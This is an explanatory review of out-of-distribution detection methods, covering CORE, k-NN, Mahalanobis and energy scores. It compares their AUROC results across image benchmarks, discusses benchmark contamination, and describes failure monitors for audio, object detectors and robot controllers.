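The predicted class's score depends only on the part of the representation that lies along the class's weight vector w. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and two inputs have representations (3, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 2). Both get a class score of 3, but their remainders are (0, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 2). If the average remainder of training images in this class points along (0, 1, 0), the cosine similarities are 0.89 and −0.45, so the second input is more suspect. CORE adds this similarity to the energy score, after scaling both using their mean and spread on training data.

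The combination of the two scores averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.6% for energy alone and 81.3% for the similarity alone, and the measured correlations between the two scores were mostly low. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the scores fail on different inputs because the two parts are at right angles. That doesn't follow from the geometry, since vectors at right angles can still have related lengths and directions across inputs. The energy score also depends on the remainder, because it uses the weights of all the other classes.

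The main results gave every method only 1% of the ImageNet training data, about 13 images per class. A separate test used all of it. The table shows AUROC in per cent with all the training data, and the last column gives the average when the three ImageNet results use 1%:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet | Average | Average with 1% |
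|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| k-NN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| COMBOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 85.8 | 80.5 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 84.9 |

k-NN looks much worse than energy with 1% of the data but is slightly better on average with all of it, although it is still worse on two of the three ImageNet networks. The paper's claim that CORE has the highest average also holds only with 1% of the data. With all the data, Rajasekaran and colleagues' COMBOOD averages half a point higher than CORE because of its large lead on CIFAR-100.

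The drop in k-NN's average comes mostly from the vision transformer (ViT). On that network, its AUROC was 77.8% with all the data, 37.0% with a tenth and 44.8% with a hundredth, so it did worse than guessing with either smaller set. Yang, Kim and Bahk blame *hubness*, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few vectors to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubness alone doesn't explain why k-NN does better with the full set, whose vectors have just as many dimensions. In Sun and colleagues' earlier test, k-NN lost less than one point with a random 1% of ImageNet, but they had also reduced k from 1,000 to 10. An unsuitable k could explain some of the loss on the ViT, though probably not why a tenth of the data did worse than a hundredth. Anyone who plans to store a small sample should test it on the network they will use.

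k-NN needs more memory and time than the other scores. For the ResNet-50, k-NN with the 1% sample took 0.34 milliseconds per image and 105 megabytes. The full set takes about 10 gigabytes. CORE needs 8 megabytes and less than 0.001 milliseconds, Mahalanobis++ needs 32 megabytes and about 0.01 milliseconds, and energy stores nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that k-NN could increase computing time by orders of magnitude, whereas Sun and colleagues measured an increase of only about 3 milliseconds on the full set. Computing time depends heavily on the search software. Zhang and colleagues add that stored representations of training images could expose private data to an attacker.

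### Why the rankings change

Some scores depend on a particular type of network. ASH had an AUROC of 83.7% with the ResNet-50 but only 36.8% with the ViT. In a ResNet, most entries of the representation are small or zero and a few are large, so ASH does little harm by removing the small ones. A transformer's entries are spread on both sides of zero, and removing the small ones destroys useful information. The largest probability varied much less, with AUROCs of 78.8% and 79.9%.

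However, transformers can sometimes help distance scores. In Galesso and colleagues' tests on road scenes, the distance to stored local vectors beat the output score only when the encoder was a transformer.

Training can also affect how well networks of the same type detect OOD inputs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested many public ImageNet classifiers, including several versions of one vision transformer. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, clearly did better than versions that started from CLIP. Some of the most accurate classifiers were surprisingly poor at OOD detection.

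The ImageNet-21K transformer with the plain Mahalanobis distance was the best combination tested. On the same transformer, k-NN did much worse than the largest probability. The plain Mahalanobis distance often did worse with other networks, while the relative version improved on the largest probability fairly consistently. A good result for one distance score is therefore weak evidence for another.

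The comparison also depends on how researchers chose the OOD images. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which are exactly the images on which output scores fail. In the CORE experiments with a ResNet-50 and 1% of the data, k-NN had an AUROC of 89.1% on ImageNet-O and energy had 75.0%. On NINCO, which was not built this way, k-NN had 60.2% and energy had 79.5%. A benchmark that includes ImageNet-O therefore gives distance scores an advantage they may not have elsewhere.

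### OOD images that contain ID objects

Many images in OOD test sets are not OOD. An image labelled "sky" may show an airplane, which is one of ImageNet's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and counted those that contained an ImageNet object:

| OOD test set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
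| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD group for ImageNet. If a perfect detector scored its contaminated images like any other ID images, the AUROC on this set would be 0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 100% = 79.2%. Yet CORE reached 83.1% with the Swin transformer. Evidently, detectors score many of the contaminated images as more likely to be OOD than ordinary ID images, perhaps because the ID object is small or in the background, which raises their AUROC.

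This can penalise a better network. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise anything in the picture, and the benchmark counts this as a successful detection.

The contamination also made the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over the largest probability look smaller. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR95 by 33.2% for the distance and by 25.6% for the largest probability on the same transformer. On Places, the reductions were 26.3% and 19.6%.

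*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two cleaner alternatives, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by checking each of its 5,879 images by hand. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Zhang and colleagues exclude a resized version of the LSUN scenes because visible processing artefacts make the images trivially easy to detect. The CORE comparison still includes resized LSUN for CIFAR-100, where COMBOOD reaches 99.0% and 99.7% with the two networks. The order of the two best average scores in that comparison depends on this dataset. Without it, COMBOOD's average with all the training data falls from 85.8% to 85.0%, and CORE is ahead again at about 85.3%.

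### Sound, object detection and robots

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied Sun and colleagues' method to sound. They trained a small network, MobileNet, on either six human vocal sounds, such as coughs and sneezes, or 31 spoken English keywords. In each case, they used seven other sound collections as OOD data. All the scores used the same trained network.

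With vocal sounds as ID data, k-NN had an average FPR95 of 43.9%, compared with 61.8% for the best competitor, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. The gain was largest on short spoken words. The network could only classify sounds into six vocal classes, so it had to assign each word to one of them. It often did so with high confidence, even though the word's representation was far from the stored ones.

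With keywords as ID data, the averages were closer, at 17.0% for k-NN and 20.0% for ODIN. ODIN did better on five of the seven OOD collections, mostly by a small margin. k-NN did better on the two that most resembled the training data, Spanish keywords (39.4% against 56.2%) and other spoken commands (52.3% against 63.4%). On ImageNet, by contrast, k-NN had the most trouble with near-OOD inputs.

The results also depended on the choice of network. With EfficientNet, k-NN's large lead on vocal sounds disappeared (16.7% against 16.8% for ODIN), while its lead on keywords grew to 13 points over the next best score. Bukhsh and Saeed did not include the Mahalanobis distance, so their study can't show whether comparing inputs with individual neighbours was necessary.

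Object detectors, which locate objects in an image, need a different kind of monitor, because the dangerous error for a system that has to notice people is to miss one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether a k-NN score could identify images in which a standard detector, YOLOv8, had missed a person. They measured distances in three of YOLOv8's internal layers and rejected images whose distances exceeded a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

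YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary test photographs and 65.1% of the people in images that k-NN accepted, so rejecting unfamiliar images hardly helped. This is to be expected, since detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and an image can contain such a person without being unusual. The k-NN score also used features averaged over all positions, which further reduced a small person's effect on it.

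The paper's own method raised the figure to 84.5%. It compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, an image network trained without labels, and learns from tens of thousands of images which ones YOLOv8 gets wrong. It uses far more information than k-NN, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the distance alone. On images in new styles, the trained method was only slightly better, averaging 34.2% over six styles against 32.8% for k-NN, and k-NN was better on sketches and handmade objects. Distance was more competitive when the errors came with an obvious change in appearance.

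Robot controllers show a similar division. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) work with networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of planned movements. These networks refine random noise into a plan, so the same scene can produce different representations. To remove this variation, Seligmann and colleagues always compute the representation from the same noise. They then measure a Mahalanobis distance for each planned movement and take the largest.

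A second score compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. Large disagreements suggest that the robot keeps changing its mind. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for one of the two controllers on real robots, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Distance | Disagreement between plans | Combined |
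|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The distance did better than disagreement between successive plans on the drawer task and worse on blocks and cups. The distance can react before the robot moves erratically, but a robot may also fail in a familiar-looking scene because its successive plans don't fit together. Combining the two scores did worse than disagreement alone on blocks and cups, but it means a user needn't know in advance which kind of failure to expect. Seligmann and colleagues ran about 80 trials per controller and task, so small differences are uncertain.

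### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks leave out adjacent OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues decided against splitting a dataset's classes into ID and OOD, because this leaves fewer of each. Instead, they include OOD images from the same source as the ID data, such as the two CIFAR datasets, which come from one larger collection. Using the same source removes many differences in style, but the classes can still be much easier to tell apart than two models of car.

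In practice, new classes and changes in appearance also occur together. Zhang and colleagues test this combination by adding corrupted photographs, drawings and a newly collected test set to the ID images. The detector should accept these additions because they show known classes. On ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most methods. With the largest class probability as the score, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

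Flagging the altered images was not clearly an error, although the benchmark counts it as one. The ResNet-50's accuracy was only 54.35% on the expanded ID set, compared with 76.18% on the original one. A user who wants to avoid wrong predictions would want some of these images rejected.

Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they chose NINCO's classes themselves, because no one can draw a random sample of all the OOD inputs a system might meet in use. They recommend publishing results for each class, since an average depends on the choice of classes and can hide serious failures. Their best detector, the transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal pictures as in-distribution, mostly confusing the seal with the sea lion, and 84% of doughnut pictures, confusing doughnuts with bagels.

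The Mahalanobis distance also has a weakness on single-colour images that an average over natural photographs doesn't show. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, another type of image network, it did well on NINCO but accepted every black, white or grey image. A blocked or broken camera could easily produce such images.
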